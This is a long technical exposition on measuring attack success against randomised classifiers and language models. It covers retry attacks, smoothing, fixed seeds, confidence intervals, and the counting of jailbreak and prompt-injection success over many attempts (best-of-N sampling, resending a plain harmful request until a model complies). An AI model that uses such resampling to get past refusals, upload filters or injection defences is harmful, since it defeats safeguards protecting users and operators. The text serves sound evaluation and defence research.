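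Suppose a service tosses a fair coin for each answer to choose between classifier A and classifier B. For one image, one candidate fools only A, another fools only B, and none fools both. An attacker who chooses either of these candidates before the toss succeeds with probability 1/2. An attacker who sees the toss first can pick the matching candidate and always succeed, so the risk is 1.

Without an attacker, such a mixture has no advantage, because its error rate is the average of the two classifiers' error rates and the better classifier alone does at least as well. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) proves more generally that randomisation is unnecessary for minimising the ordinary error rate. Randomisation can help under attack. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) constructs the second classifier so that effective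 attacks on one of the two fail on the other, and argues that, in a simplified version of the problem, such a mixture can outperform any deterministic classifier.

How much a mixture helps depends on how often the two classifiers have separate weaknesses. The table describes 100 images and a fair coin.

| Classifiers the attacker can fool | Images | Risk if the attacker chooses first | Risk if the draw comes first |
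|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only B | 15 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both, but only with different candidates | 40 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both, with the same candidate | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| **Average over the 100 images** | | **35%** | **55%** |

Classifier A alone has a risk of 50%, and B alone has a risk of 60%. Randomising between them gives a lower risk than either if the attacker has to choose before the toss, but a higher risk than A alone if the attacker sees the outcome first.

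*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) shows that, in general, mixing two classifiers can beat both of them only if the share of images in the fourth row is larger than the difference between their risks. Here the share is 40% and the difference is 10%. The paper also shows that choosing between two classifiers with a fair coin can never bring the risk below half of the larger individual risk. The mixture in the example would reach this limit, with a risk of 30% (half of B's), if all 50 images on which A is vulnerable belonged in the fourth row.

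In practice, if the classifier draws new, unpredictable numbers for each answer, the attacker has to choose a candidate before the draw. EV-CSA uses this order. If the numbers stay fixed on one installation, an attacker who can query it gradually learns which candidates work there, and so comes closer to knowing what an attacker who had seen the draw would know.

The usual white-box attack on randomised defences, *expectation over transformation* (EOT), also assumes that the attacker chooses first. It averages over many draws at each step to look for a single candidate with a high s. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes EOT as the standard way to evaluate defences whose gradient (the direction that most increases the classifier's error) varies at random. EOT would be a poor test if the attacker could discover the classifier's random numbers, since the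 attacker could then optimise against those numbers alone.

### Robustness as a distance between output distributions

Running an attack gives only a lower bound on the risk. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, define robustness in a way that gives an upper bound. They treat a randomised classifier as a function m that assigns each image x a probability distribution m(x) over labels, from which the classifier draws one label as its output. A deterministic classifier is the special case in which one label has probability 1.

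The classifier is robust at level γ if, for every image x and every x′ within ε of it,

D(m(x), m(x′)) ≤ γ,

where D measures how far apart two distributions are. Their main choice for D is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of labels. Suppose a classifier labels an image "4" with probability 90% and "9" with probability 10%, and a candidate changes this to 70% and 30%. The total variation distance is 0.2.

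An attacker who changes nothing produces a distance of zero, which avoids the flaw in the untargeted version of EV-CSA.

The definition leads directly to a bound on every attack. Let p be the probability that the classifier mislabels the starting image. "Any label except the true one" is a set of labels, so its probability can rise by at most γ:

s ≤ p + γ.

Averaged over all images, the risk under attack is therefore at most the natural error rate plus γ. The bound holds for white-box attackers and attackers with unlimited queries, if they choose the candidate before the random draw.

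It bounds the single-draw rate, and its implications for the other criteria differ greatly. If p = 0.05 and γ = 0.2 for every image, no candidate can have an s above 0.25. Majority success is then impossible, but a candidate that reaches 0.25 succeeds at least once in ten independent attempts with probability 94%, so an attacker who may keep trying can easily fool a classifier that is provably robust in this sense.

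The definition doesn't require the classifier to be accurate. One that picks one of ten labels at random, whatever the image, has γ = 0 and an error rate of 90%. A useful classifier can't have a very small γ, because its output has to change between classes. Suppose it always labels one image "4" and another "9", and the images are an L2 distance of 5 apart. With ε = 0.5, ten steps lead from one to the other. The distance between the two images' output distributions is 1, so at least one step must change the distribution by 0.1 or more, and γ cannot be less than 0.1. A deterministic classifier makes the whole change in one step, so its γ is 1 and the bound is useless.

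Pinot and colleagues achieve a smaller γ by adding Gaussian noise, random numbers from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, to every pixel before the network sees the image. The noisy versions of x and x′ are then two overlapping clouds of images. If x and x′ are an L2 distance of at most ε apart, the total variation distance between the clouds is at most

2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Whatever the network then computes from the noisy image cannot push the two distributions further apart, so this value serves as γ for any network. For ε = 0.5 it is 0.38 with σ = 0.5 and 0.20 with σ = 1. More noise improves the guarantee but makes the images harder to recognise, so the natural error rate rises.

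On CIFAR-10, Pinot and colleagues report an accuracy above 82% on unaltered images and a guaranteed accuracy of 45% against any attack that changes an image by at most 0.5 in L2 distance. They ran the classifier once on each test image, which matches a guarantee about single random draws. An attacker who can try each image several times could succeed on well over 55% of them.

Their other choice for D, the *Rényi divergence*, depends on the ratios of the two distributions' probabilities instead of the differences. It has a parameter β > 1, and a larger β gives more weight to the largest ratios. With γ now measured by this divergence, the risk under attack is at most

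(e^γ × natural error rate)^((β − 1)/β).

For Gaussian noise, γ = βε²/(2σ²). The printed theorem has σ in place of σ², but its proof has the square. The Rényi bound is tighter than the total variation bound for classifiers that rarely make mistakes. With ε = 0.5, σ = 1 and a natural error rate of 1%, the total variation bound is 21%, while the Rényi bound with β = 6 is 4%. With a natural error rate of 18%, the total variation bound is 38%, and the Rényi bound is about 40% even for the best β.

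### Majority votes and randomised smoothing

A classifier can also use its random numbers many times before it answers. Region-based classification, a defence by Cao and Gong that Sharad and colleagues tested, draws 10,000 images at random from a small region around the input, classifies each of them and returns the most common label. *Randomised smoothing* does the same with Gaussian noise. In its ideal form it returns the label that the network would give most often over all possible noise:

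c(x) = argmax over k of Pr[h(x + z) = k],

where h is the network and z the noise. This ideal classifier is deterministic, although its definition refers to random numbers. No program can try every z, so real implementations take a vote over a limited number of noisy copies. Lucas and colleagues give 100 as the number in the original work.

The table shows how a vote changes the probability that a candidate succeeds, for a classifier with two labels.

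| s on one draw | Vote of 11 | Vote of 101 | Vote of 10,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.4 | 25% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 0.49 | 47% | 42% | 2% |
| 0.6 | 75% | 98% | over 99.9% |

As the number of votes grows, the share of wrong answers among them settles near s, so the vote is almost always right when s is below 1/2 and almost always wrong when s is above 1/2. Each candidate's success probability therefore approaches 0 or 1, as with a deterministic classifier. With two labels, the single-draw success rate against a vote over many runs is the same as the majority success rate against the classifier without a vote. A classifier that averages scores over many runs also approaches a deterministic classifier, but its limit is the one in Nguyen and colleagues' formula.

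Voting can help or hurt the defender. It makes the candidate with s = 0.4 fail almost every time, but it turns the one with s = 0.6 into a reliable adversarial example.

Under Pinot and colleagues' definition, if a classifier is robust at level γ in total variation, a candidate can lower the probability of the most likely label by at most γ and raise that of any other by at most γ. An attacker therefore cannot change the outcome of an ideal vote if the most likely label leads the next by more than 2γ. With γ = 0.2, a lead of 80% to 15% is safe, but an attacker might turn a lead of 55% to 40% into 35% to 60%. For images with a safe lead, the vote turns a limit on s into a guarantee that no candidate within ε changes the label.

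The guarantee depends on the sampled noise being representative of all possible noise. Lucas and colleagues point out that it no longer holds if the defender reuses the same noise for every prediction, because an attacker who knows the seed can optimise against that particular set. In their white-box experiments, however, the attack succeeded about equally often against fixed and fresh noise once the defender used about five or more noisy copies per prediction. This is probably because votes over different sets of noise mostly agree, so knowing which set is used helps the attacker little.

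Agreement is weakest where the vote is nearly tied. If each vote uses 10,001 noise samples, a candidate with s = 0.49 still wins about one vote in fifty, and it has another chance each time the classifier draws fresh noise.

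## What happens when the attacker may try again

EV-CSA runs the classifier once on each candidate and accepts only one candidate for each starting image. Its score is therefore the same whether a real attacker would have to give up after a failure or could send the same file again. Lucas and colleagues study attackers who can resend one input until the classifier gets it wrong. Since the input never changes, the attacker needs only the returned labels, not scores or knowledge of the model. People who take turns sending the same input count as one attacker. The name "Nag Factor" comes from research on children who repeat a request until their parents give in.

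In this threat model every try is both a query and a submission, because the attacker sees the model's answer and a wrong answer counts as a successful attack. Lucas and colleagues have in mind services where a try is cheap and carries little risk, and where a single misclassification is worth a lot to the attacker. An upload filter for forbidden pictures would be an example.

The two ways of scoring can give opposite impressions of the same defence. Suppose a defence lowers a candidate's success probability s from 1 to 0.5. Under EV-CSA, the attack is half as successful, but an attacker with ten independent tries still succeeds 99.9% of the time. To cover retries, a tester could let the Attack oracle run C up to k times on the one permitted candidate and add 1 to n if any run produces the wanted label. The average of n/N would then be the rate of success within k attempts.

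### Accuracy after k tries

Lucas and colleagues do the calculation from the defender's side. Let p be the probability that the classifier labels a given input correctly on one draw. If the draws are independent, it labels the input correctly k times in a row with probability p^k. They compare this with a version of the classifier that resets its random seed before every prediction. That version always gives the same answer to the same input, so the attacker gains nothing by retrying it.

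On some inputs, p^k, the probability that the randomised version survives k tries, can exceed the accuracy of the version with the fixed seed, contrary to the claim that it never can. On any one input, the fixed version is either always right or always wrong. If p = 0.8 and the fixed seed produces a wrong answer, the fixed version fails on the first try, while the randomised version survives ten tries with probability 0.8¹⁰ = 10.7%.

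The claim does hold on average. A seed chosen at random gives the right answer to an input with probability p, so the fixed version's expected accuracy is the average of p over all inputs, however often the attacker tries. The randomised version draws a new seed on each try and must be right every time, so its accuracy after k tries is the average of p^k. Since p lies between 0 and 1, p^k is never larger than p, so the randomised version's accuracy is never higher than the fixed version's expected accuracy.

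If a classifier always labels 50 of 100 images correctly and labels the other 50 correctly on 80% of draws, its accuracy on a single draw is 90%. The table shows how many images each version is expected to get right on all ten tries.

| Images | Number | Fixed seed | Fresh draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| p = 0.8, fixed seed gives the right answer | 40 | 40 | 4.3 |
| p = 0.8, fixed seed gives a wrong answer | 10 | 0 | 1.1 |
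| Total | 100 | 90 | 55.4 |

The randomised version's accuracy falls from 90% to about 55%, and as the attacker makes more tries it approaches 50%, the share of images on which it never errs. The fixed version's 90% is an average over possible seeds, and an operator may draw a bad one. A larger test set does not correct for a bad seed, because the same noise applies to every image. But the operator can try several seeds and keep one that works well.

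How fast accuracy falls over repeated tries depends on how errors are spread across images, as well as on single-draw accuracy. If every image had a probability p = 0.9 of being classified correctly on each draw, accuracy would fall from 90% on the first try to 0.9¹⁰ = 35% after ten. If 90 of 100 images had p = 1 and the other ten had p = 0, it would stay at 90%. These are the two extremes, so a classifier with 90% single-draw accuracy can have anywhere from 35% to 90% accuracy after ten tries.

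### The test on randomised smoothing

Lucas and colleagues measured the effect on randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of the input. For each CIFAR-10 test image, they made 100,000 noisy copies and recorded the network's label for each. They then shuffled these labels, divided them into groups of n, and took the most common label in each group as one prediction. With the original n = 100, this gives 1,000 predictions per image, and the share of correct ones is an estimate of p. The version with a fixed seed needed only one prediction per image.

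For every n tested, including 100, repeated tries made the randomised version less accurate than the fixed one. The attacker in this experiment resends an ordinary photograph, with no adversarial alteration described, until the vote is wrong.

Chance errors occur mainly in close votes. Suppose there are two labels and the network labels 60% of an image's noisy copies correctly. A vote over 101 copies is then wrong about 2% of the time, but an attacker with 100 tries succeeds with probability 87%. The operator can use more copies per vote, and smoothing as first designed can also abstain when no label has a clear enough lead. Abstaining stops the attacker from repeating a query until a vote goes wrong, provided the service treats an abstention as a refusal.

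The fixed version's accuracy does not fall in this test because the attacker never changes the input. An attacker with ten tries against a deterministic classifier would do better to send ten different candidates. Another experiment by Lucas and colleagues suggests how much this could help. They ran a white-box attack on k-Winners-Take-All, a deterministic defence. Of the images that at least one of their search methods could break, one run of the attack broke 63%, ten runs broke 86% and twenty runs broke 91%. These runs used the network's gradients instead of answers from a service, but they show that repeated attempts also help against a classifier without randomness. The Nag Factor is the extra gain that randomness gives an attacker who keeps sending the same input.

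### What a fixed seed gives up

Fixing the seed is acceptable only if the defence still resists a more capable attacker. Lucas and colleagues tested this with white-box attacks on three defences. For smoothing, fixed and fresh noise were about equally robust once each vote used a few copies. The two versions were also almost equally robust for a defence that adds noise to the image and then cleans it with an energy-based model (a network that scores how natural an input looks).

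The exception was DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then removes the noise with a diffusion model. The table gives its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against a standard white-box attack.

| Random numbers | Robust accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed seed | 67% | 33% |
| Two seeds in alternation | 83% | 17% |
| Fresh for each prediction | 88% | 12% |

A cycle of three seeds did as well as fresh random numbers. Lucas and colleagues point out that the fixed version keeps 76% of the original's robustness, and infer that most of the protection comes from the denoising, which seems right. But they also report that making a defence deterministic does not reduce its robustness. Here, against an attacker who gets one attempt, removing DiffPure's randomness lowered robustness by 21 percentage points and made the attack succeed almost three times as often.

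One possible explanation is that many candidates fool the classifier only under the seed the attack used to prepare them. If 33% of candidates work under their own seed and none work under another, then with two alternating seeds the tester scores half of that 33% under the wrong seed. The success rate would be 16.5% and the accuracy 83.5%. With three seeds, the accuracy would be 89%. Both accuracies are close to the measured ones, but the calculation ignores images that the classifier mislabels under every seed, so part of the agreement may be luck.

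If this explanation is correct, the second seed protects against only one attempt, because an attacker who sends the same candidate twice in a row meets both seeds, and accuracy returns to 67%. With fresh random numbers, the decline depends on how p varies between images, which the reported figures do not show. If every candidate failed on 88% of draws, accuracy would be 68% after three tries and 60% after four, and the latter is worse than with the fixed seed. If 12% of candidates always worked and the rest never did, accuracy would stay at 88%.

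With a fixed seed, smoothing also loses its certificate, the guarantee described earlier. An operator who wants that guarantee therefore has a reason to keep using fresh noise, even though fixed noise resisted the tested attack equally well. Lucas and colleagues find this mismatch between theory and experiment puzzling and suggest further work on what an attacker gains from knowing the seed.

### Natural errors and limits on repetition

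Retries also raise the chance of an error when there is no attack. If a classifier mislabels an unaltered image on 1% of draws, the probability of at least one error in 100 draws is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%. An attack's success rate within k attempts therefore needs to be compared with the error rate on unaltered images within the same k attempts. The table compares a candidate that succeeds on 5% of draws with an unaltered image that the classifier gets wrong on 1%.

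| Tries | Candidate | Unaltered image | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 1.0% | 4.0 |
| 10 | 40.1% | 9.6% | 30.6 |
| 50 | 92.3% | 39.5% | 52.8 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 63.4% | 36.0 |
| 500 | 100.0% | 99.3% | 0.7 |

As the number of attempts k increases, the difference between the attack's success rate and the baseline first grows and then vanishes, so a tester can make the same attack look strong or pointless by choosing k. A high baseline is still a problem for an operator, because a filter that lets an unaltered forbidden picture through after 100 uploads has failed without an adversarial example.

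For the attacker's chance of success to grow with retries, the 1% error must also be random on each image. If the classifier is always wrong on one image in a hundred and always right on the others, its natural error rate is still 1%, but retries don't help.

An operator can keep the randomness and limit the retries instead. With s = 0.01, a limit of five tries keeps the attacker's chance of success below 5%. With s = 0.1, the chance is 10% on the first try, so a limit is useful only if s is small. The limit also has to apply per input rather than per account, because twenty people with five tries each have 100 tries in total.

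If the operator blocks suspicious senders, the number of tries becomes random. Suppose that each failed try leads to a block with probability h, and that the attacker otherwise continues for as long as it takes. The probability of ever succeeding is then

s / (s + h − sh).

For s = 0.01, this probability is 50% if h is also 0.01, and 9% if h is 0.1. It depends mainly on how likely a failure is to cause a block (h) compared with how likely a try is to succeed (s).

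A third possibility is to store the first answer to each input and return it whenever that input arrives again. Noise determined by the input, as described earlier, has the same effect without the storage. Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, use this kind of determinism for a different reason, in a defence against people who copy a classifier by training their own model on its answers. If each answer contained new noise, the copier could send one input many times and average the noise away. In their design, a repeated query returns exactly the same answer and so reveals nothing new. The drawback, in the variant that deliberately changes some labels, is that the same inputs get a wrong label every time. They consider this arguably better for a deployed service than answers that vary.

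Stored answers have the same two weaknesses against evasion as noise fixed by the input, described earlier. A candidate that has worked once will work again, and an attacker can get a new random draw for a failed candidate by making an irrelevant change to it. The fixed seed of Lucas and colleagues has the first weakness but largely avoids the second. It applies the same noise to every image, so a tiny change to the image will rarely change the answer.

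### Language models that sample their answers

Most language models draw each piece of text from a probability distribution, so a model can refuse a prompt on one run and comply with it on the next. The *temperature* setting controls how random the draws are. At temperature zero the model always picks the most likely piece, which is roughly what a fixed seed does for a classifier. Jailbreak researchers therefore face the same counting problem, with a harmful request in place of the starting image. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026), for example, defines a success rate at N attempts and allows the success probability to differ between requests.

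Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing two attack success rates, treating each rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. It must make sense to compare the two probabilities, and each rate must be a valid measurement of its own probability. Rates based on different numbers of attempts violate the first condition, however carefully the tester measures them.

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a published comparison of two jailbreaking methods on Llama 2, a language model by Meta. Generation Exploitation (GE) had a success rate of 89%, and Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) had 31%. For GCG, the testers generated one response to each request. For GE, they generated eight responses with each of 49 model settings, used a scoring program to choose the most promising of the 392 responses, and counted a success if that one was harmful. If the model answers a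 request only 1% of the time, it has a 98% chance of answering at least once in 392 tries. The figures therefore don't show that GE is the better method. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest scoring GCG on 392 of the 500 prompts it produces during its search for each request.

They also tested how much of GE's success came from the settings and how much from the number of draws. For each of 100 harmful requests, they drew 49 responses under each of the 49 settings. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% under almost all settings, but the rate of at least one success in 49 attempts rose with the temperature. At higher temperatures, the success probability fell for many requests but rose from practically zero to slightly above zero for many others, and those are the requests for which retries matter.

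The average success rate per attempt can stay the same while the success rate within k attempts changes a lot, as with the two sets of candidates compared earlier. Suppose that at a low temperature a model always answers 20 of the 100 requests and never answers the others, while at a high temperature it answers each request on 20% of draws. The average is 20% at both temperatures, but the success rate within 49 attempts rises from 20% to almost 100%.

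Repeating a plain request can succeed about as often as an elaborate jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 unaltered requests from an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks and sent each one 50 times, at a high temperature, to the smaller version of Llama 2. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. In the earlier comparison, which also scored about 50 attempts, the best jailbreak reached 88% and most of the others stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, and many of the requests were harmless, so the 83% doesn't measure danger. But it shows that a method scored on its best of k attempts should have to beat k repetitions of the plain request. This baseline corresponds to the unaltered image in the table above.

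Researchers use "Top-1" for two different counts, so results can be confusing even when the number of attempts is agreed. Suppose one prompt template works on the first five of ten requests and another works on the last five. The success rate is 100% if a request counts as a success when either template works on it, but 50% if the tester reports the rate of the better template.

### How success probabilities vary

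Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, directly measured how success rates vary between attacks. They had a language model write 384 attacks and ran each one 50 times, word for word, against a simulated application built on GPT-4o. The average of the 384 success rates estimates the single-draw rate. The distribution of rates had a peak near zero, and a smaller group of attacks had much higher rates. Two sets of attacks can therefore have the same average even if one contains more attacks worth repeating.

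An attacker with a fixed number of tries has to choose between repeating one attack and trying others. Suppose one attack in ten succeeds on half of its tries and the rest never succeed, so the average success rate is 5%. An attacker who picks one attack at random and sends it ten times succeeds at least once about 10% of the time, while an attacker who picks ten at random and sends each once does so about 40% of the time. If the attacker needs only one success and knows nothing about the attacks, trying different attacks is never worse than repeating one. Repeating an attack makes sense when it has already worked or when the attacker has no other.

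Some attackers need more than one success. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a request as broken only if all k attempts succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability s, this has probability s^k, which falls as k grows, whereas the probability of at least one success rises. With s = 0.4 and k = 10, the probability that all attempts succeed is 0.01%, and the probability that at least one does is 99.4%. "Success rate over ten attempts" is therefore ambiguous unless the tester says which of the two it is.

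### One attempt and many in a system card

Anthropic's system card for its language model Claude Opus 5, a July 2026 report on safety and capability tests, includes tests of *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model will read during a task, such as a web page. On one benchmark, an attacker had a 0.2% chance of succeeding in one attempt and a 2.0% chance within 15. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, is its most robust model so far on this benchmark.

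The card also compares the 3.1% success rate for one attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol with the 2.0% for 15 attempts on Opus 5. The attempt counts differ, but the conclusion is sound. More attempts can only raise a success rate, so attacks on Opus 5 have the lower rate at both one attempt and 15. The comparison of GE with GCG fails because the method with the higher rate also had more attempts.

For other tests, the card reports both the share of all attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which at least one did. The table shows results without additional safeguards, for models that write out their reasoning before acting. The last column gives the calculated share of scenarios in which at least one attempt would have succeeded if every attempt had the same, independent chance of success.

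| Model and task | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | If chances were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 (33%) | 67% |
| Opus 5, computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 (7%) | 66% |
| Opus 5, browser | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 (9%) | 31% |
| Opus 4.8, browser | 10 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 (63%) | 98% |

The first two rows have nearly the same share of successful attempts, but the share of broken scenarios differs by a factor of more than four. In the computer-use test, all the successes, about 15 out of 2,800 attempts, fell in a single scenario. The two measures can also rank systems differently. In the computer-use test of Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, 7.14% of attempts succeeded when the model wrote out its reasoning and 6.21% when it did not, but attackers broke seven scenarios with reasoning and nine without it. With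 only 14 scenarios, this difference may be chance.

Results for older models show the same flattening as the number of attempts grows. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time in one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the rates would be 38% within ten and 99% within 100. The estimate for ten attempts is roughly right, but the one for 100 is far too high because attacks succeed early on the easy cases and the hard ones remain. VentureBeat reported in March 2026 that a single attempt on Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time, and that attackers succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, success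 within 200 would be practically certain.

In the tests with many attempts, these attackers refine their attacks instead of resending one input, so the attempts are not independent draws with a constant s. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that near-identical repetitions, independent variations and adaptive attacks produce different curves. It recommends reporting the rate per attempt, the cumulative rate, how varied the attempts were, and what the tester did after an early success. In June 2026, VentureBeat compared developers' documents and found rates for one and for many attempts from Anthropic, a single score from OpenAI for GPT-5.5, and no prompt injection results from Google for its Gemini 3 models.

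Anthropic calls its threat model deliberately permissive, since real attackers don't usually know the target system and each further attempt makes detection more likely. The objection is fair, but how much it matters depends on the probability h that an attacker is blocked after a failed attempt, which the card doesn't report.

Repeated attempts also magnify the errors of the judge that decides whether an attack succeeded. If a judge wrongly reports a success on 5% of refusals, independently each time, a model that always refuses will appear to fail on 5% of requests after one attempt and on 99.4% after 100. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test in which 50 harmful requests were sent 100 times each, without any jailbreak and at an ordinary temperature. A judge that looked only for typical refusal phrases found at least one success for every request, partly because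 it accepted incoherent text as an answer. Manual inspection found at least one real success for about 42% of the requests.

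## Estimating a success rate from a limited number of trials

The calculations so far have mostly assumed known success probabilities. In practice, a tester has to estimate them from two limited samples: the images the attack starts from, and the draws on which the classifier evaluates each candidate. The two samples add error in different ways.

### Variation between draws

Suppose the attacker submits N candidates with success probabilities s₁ to s_N, and the classifier makes one independent draw on each. The mean of the EV-CSA score n/N is the single-draw success rate, and its variance is

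(1/N²) × Σ sᵢ(1 − sᵢ).

A candidate adds most to the variance if its s is 0.5, and nothing if its s is 0 or 1. With N = 100 and s = 0.5 for every candidate, the variance is 0.0025 and the standard deviation is 5 percentage points, so the score falls between 40% and 60% in about 96% of games. If half of the candidates have s = 0 and the other half have s = 1, the score is exactly 50% in every game.

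Repeating the game and averaging the results reduces this variation. Sharad and colleagues ran each set of 100 candidates 200 times, which divides the standard deviation by √200, or about 14. The standard deviation of their averages due to the random draws is therefore at most 0.35 percentage points.

The formula requires the draws for different candidates to be independent. Suppose a seed decides which of two networks answers for the whole test, and all 100 candidates fool the first network but none fools the second. Every candidate has s = 0.5, yet the score is either 0% or 100%. Adding candidates does not reduce this variation, so the tester has to average over seeds. Potdevin and colleagues used ten seeds for defences that add noise to a single network, but only one run for ensembles of 15 or more perturbed networks. They expected large ensembles to correct their own errors, which is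 plausible because voting pushes s towards 0 or 1.

### Variation between images

A tester usually wants to know how the attack would do on images outside the test. The choice of test images then adds a second source of error. From here on, n stands for the number of draws per candidate, as is usual in statistics, and no longer for the number of successes. If the N images are a random sample, the variance of the measured rate is

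(τ² + w/n)/N,

where τ² is the variance of s between images and w is the average of s(1 − s). Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive this formula for AI agents that attempt the same tasks repeatedly, with tasks in place of images.

More draws reduce only w/n, while more images reduce both terms. The table gives the standard deviation in percentage points for 100 images and an average s of 0.5.

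| Success probabilities | Same images, 1 draw | Same images, 200 draws | New images, 1 draw | New images, 200 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 5.0 | 0.35 | 5.0 | 0.35 |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | 4.1 | 0.29 | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| Half 0, half 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

In the last row, each image produces the same result on every draw, so 200 draws per image provide no more information than one. The 200 runs by Sharad and colleagues therefore establish the rate for their 100 candidates, but the rate for other images could still differ by several percentage points.

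A common mistake is to count every draw as a separate image. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each, with success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The correct standard error (the estimated standard deviation of the measured rate) was 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 independent tasks gave 2.5 points, just over a third of the correct value.

With a fixed number of draws, one draw on each of many images gives the most precise average. If s is evenly spread, the average of 2,000 draws has a standard deviation of 3.0 points when the draws are divided among 100 images and 1.1 points when each is on a different image. But an additional image may take thousands of queries, since the attacker has to find a candidate for it, while an additional scoring draw takes one. Several draws per image also show how s varies among images, which a tester needs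 to know for any criterion other than the single-draw rate.

To calculate the standard error, the tester computes the success rate for each image, takes the standard deviation of these N rates and divides it by √N. The result covers both kinds of variation. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, points out that averaging the rates gives a different result from pooling the draws if the number of draws differs between images. Suppose the attack succeeds on 10 of 200 draws for one image and 9 of 10 for another. The pooled rate is 19/210, or 9%, but the average of the two rates, which gives the images equal weight, is 47.5%.

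None of this corrects for a badly chosen set of images. If the attacker picks easy images, as EV-CSA allows when N is smaller than the test set, the standard error applies only to the attack's success rate on images picked that way.

### Confidence intervals

With one draw per image, the number of successes follows a binomial distribution, whatever the spread of s between images. The simplest 95% confidence interval for the true rate p is the measured rate p̂ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, but it fails for rates near 0% or 100%. The *score interval* works better. It contains every p for which

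(p̂ − p)² ≤ z² p(1 − p)/N,

with z = 1.96. The endpoints are

[p̂ + z²/(2N) ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/N + z²/(4N²))] / (1 + z²/N).

For 40 successes on 100 images, the 95% Wilson interval is (0.419 ± 0.098)/1.038, or 31% to 50%. The *Clopper–Pearson interval* is slightly wider but guarantees at least 95% coverage, because it uses exact binomial probabilities instead of an approximation.

| Successes on 100 images | Simple interval | Score interval | Clopper–Pearson |
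|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% | 0% to 3.6% |
| 2 | −0.7% to 4.7% | 0.6% to 7.0% | 0.2% to 7.0% |
| 40 | 30% to 50% | 31% to 50% | 30% to 50% |

All three intervals assume independent trials. *Cortex* counts an attack that refines its input over several rounds as a single trial, since each round depends on the one before. An attack that makes 10,000 queries on one image likewise gives one observation of success or failure.

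Separate intervals are a poor way to compare two attacks on the same images. Suppose attack A succeeds on 40 of 100 images, and attack B succeeds on those 40 and 10 others. The attacks differ on only 10 images, and only B succeeds on them. Two equally good attacks would produce such a one-sided result about 0.2% of the time. Yet the separate score intervals, 31% to 50% for A and 40% to 60% for B, overlap, which suggests that the difference may be chance.

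Pairing can make a comparison much more precise. Milletarì and Kundu tested a language model on 104 booking tasks before and after further training, and its success rate rose from 53.4% to 62.7%. Each rate had a standard error of more than 3 points, but the standard error of the difference was only 1.1 points, because much of the variation in task difficulty affects both versions alike and cancels out.

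### Selecting candidates by their successes

When an attack tries candidates until one works, the candidate it selects depends partly on luck. Suppose every candidate has a success rate of s = 0.05, and the attack tries up to 50 of them on each image. It reports a success on 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92% of images, yet the chosen candidate works only 5% of the time on a fresh draw. The 92% correctly measures the rate of success within 50 attempts, but it overestimates how often the chosen candidates work.

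The number of tries doesn't give a reliable estimate of s either. If a tester repeats one candidate until it succeeds on try T and estimates s as 1/T, the estimate averages 16% when s is 5%. One candidate in twenty succeeds on the first try and gets an estimate of 100%.

Testing each candidate several times reduces the error but doesn't remove it. If the attacker draws 20 times on each of 50 candidates, all with s = 0.05, the best candidate will succeed on three or four draws, giving an estimated s of about 0.18.

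Selection can also find candidates that really are better. Suppose one candidate in ten has s = 0.5 and the others have s = 0.05, for an average of 9.5%. A candidate that succeeds on one draw has a 53% probability of being one with s = 0.5, and a 29% probability of succeeding on a fresh draw. Selection has tripled the attack's success rate, but a tester who reuses the draw used for selection records 100%.

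The remedy is to score the chosen candidate on new draws, as the Attack oracle in EV-CSA does. The same rule applies to the tester's own choices. Suppose a tester tries ten attack settings on 100 images each and reports only the best result. If every setting has a true success rate of 40% and the ten results are independent, the reported rate will be between 47% and 48% on average. New draws on the same candidates would not correct for a lucky choice of images, so the best setting needs to be retested on new images. In tests of language models, selection also magnifies the judge's errors, so *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* advises checking the judge on the complete selection procedure.

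### Success within k attempts

To measure success within k attempts directly, a tester can give each candidate k fresh draws and record whether any of them succeeds. Stopping at the first success is harmless here, because later draws cannot change the result. But this yields a single yes or no per image. A tester who makes n ≥ k draws, without stopping early, and counts c successes can use all of them:

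1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k).

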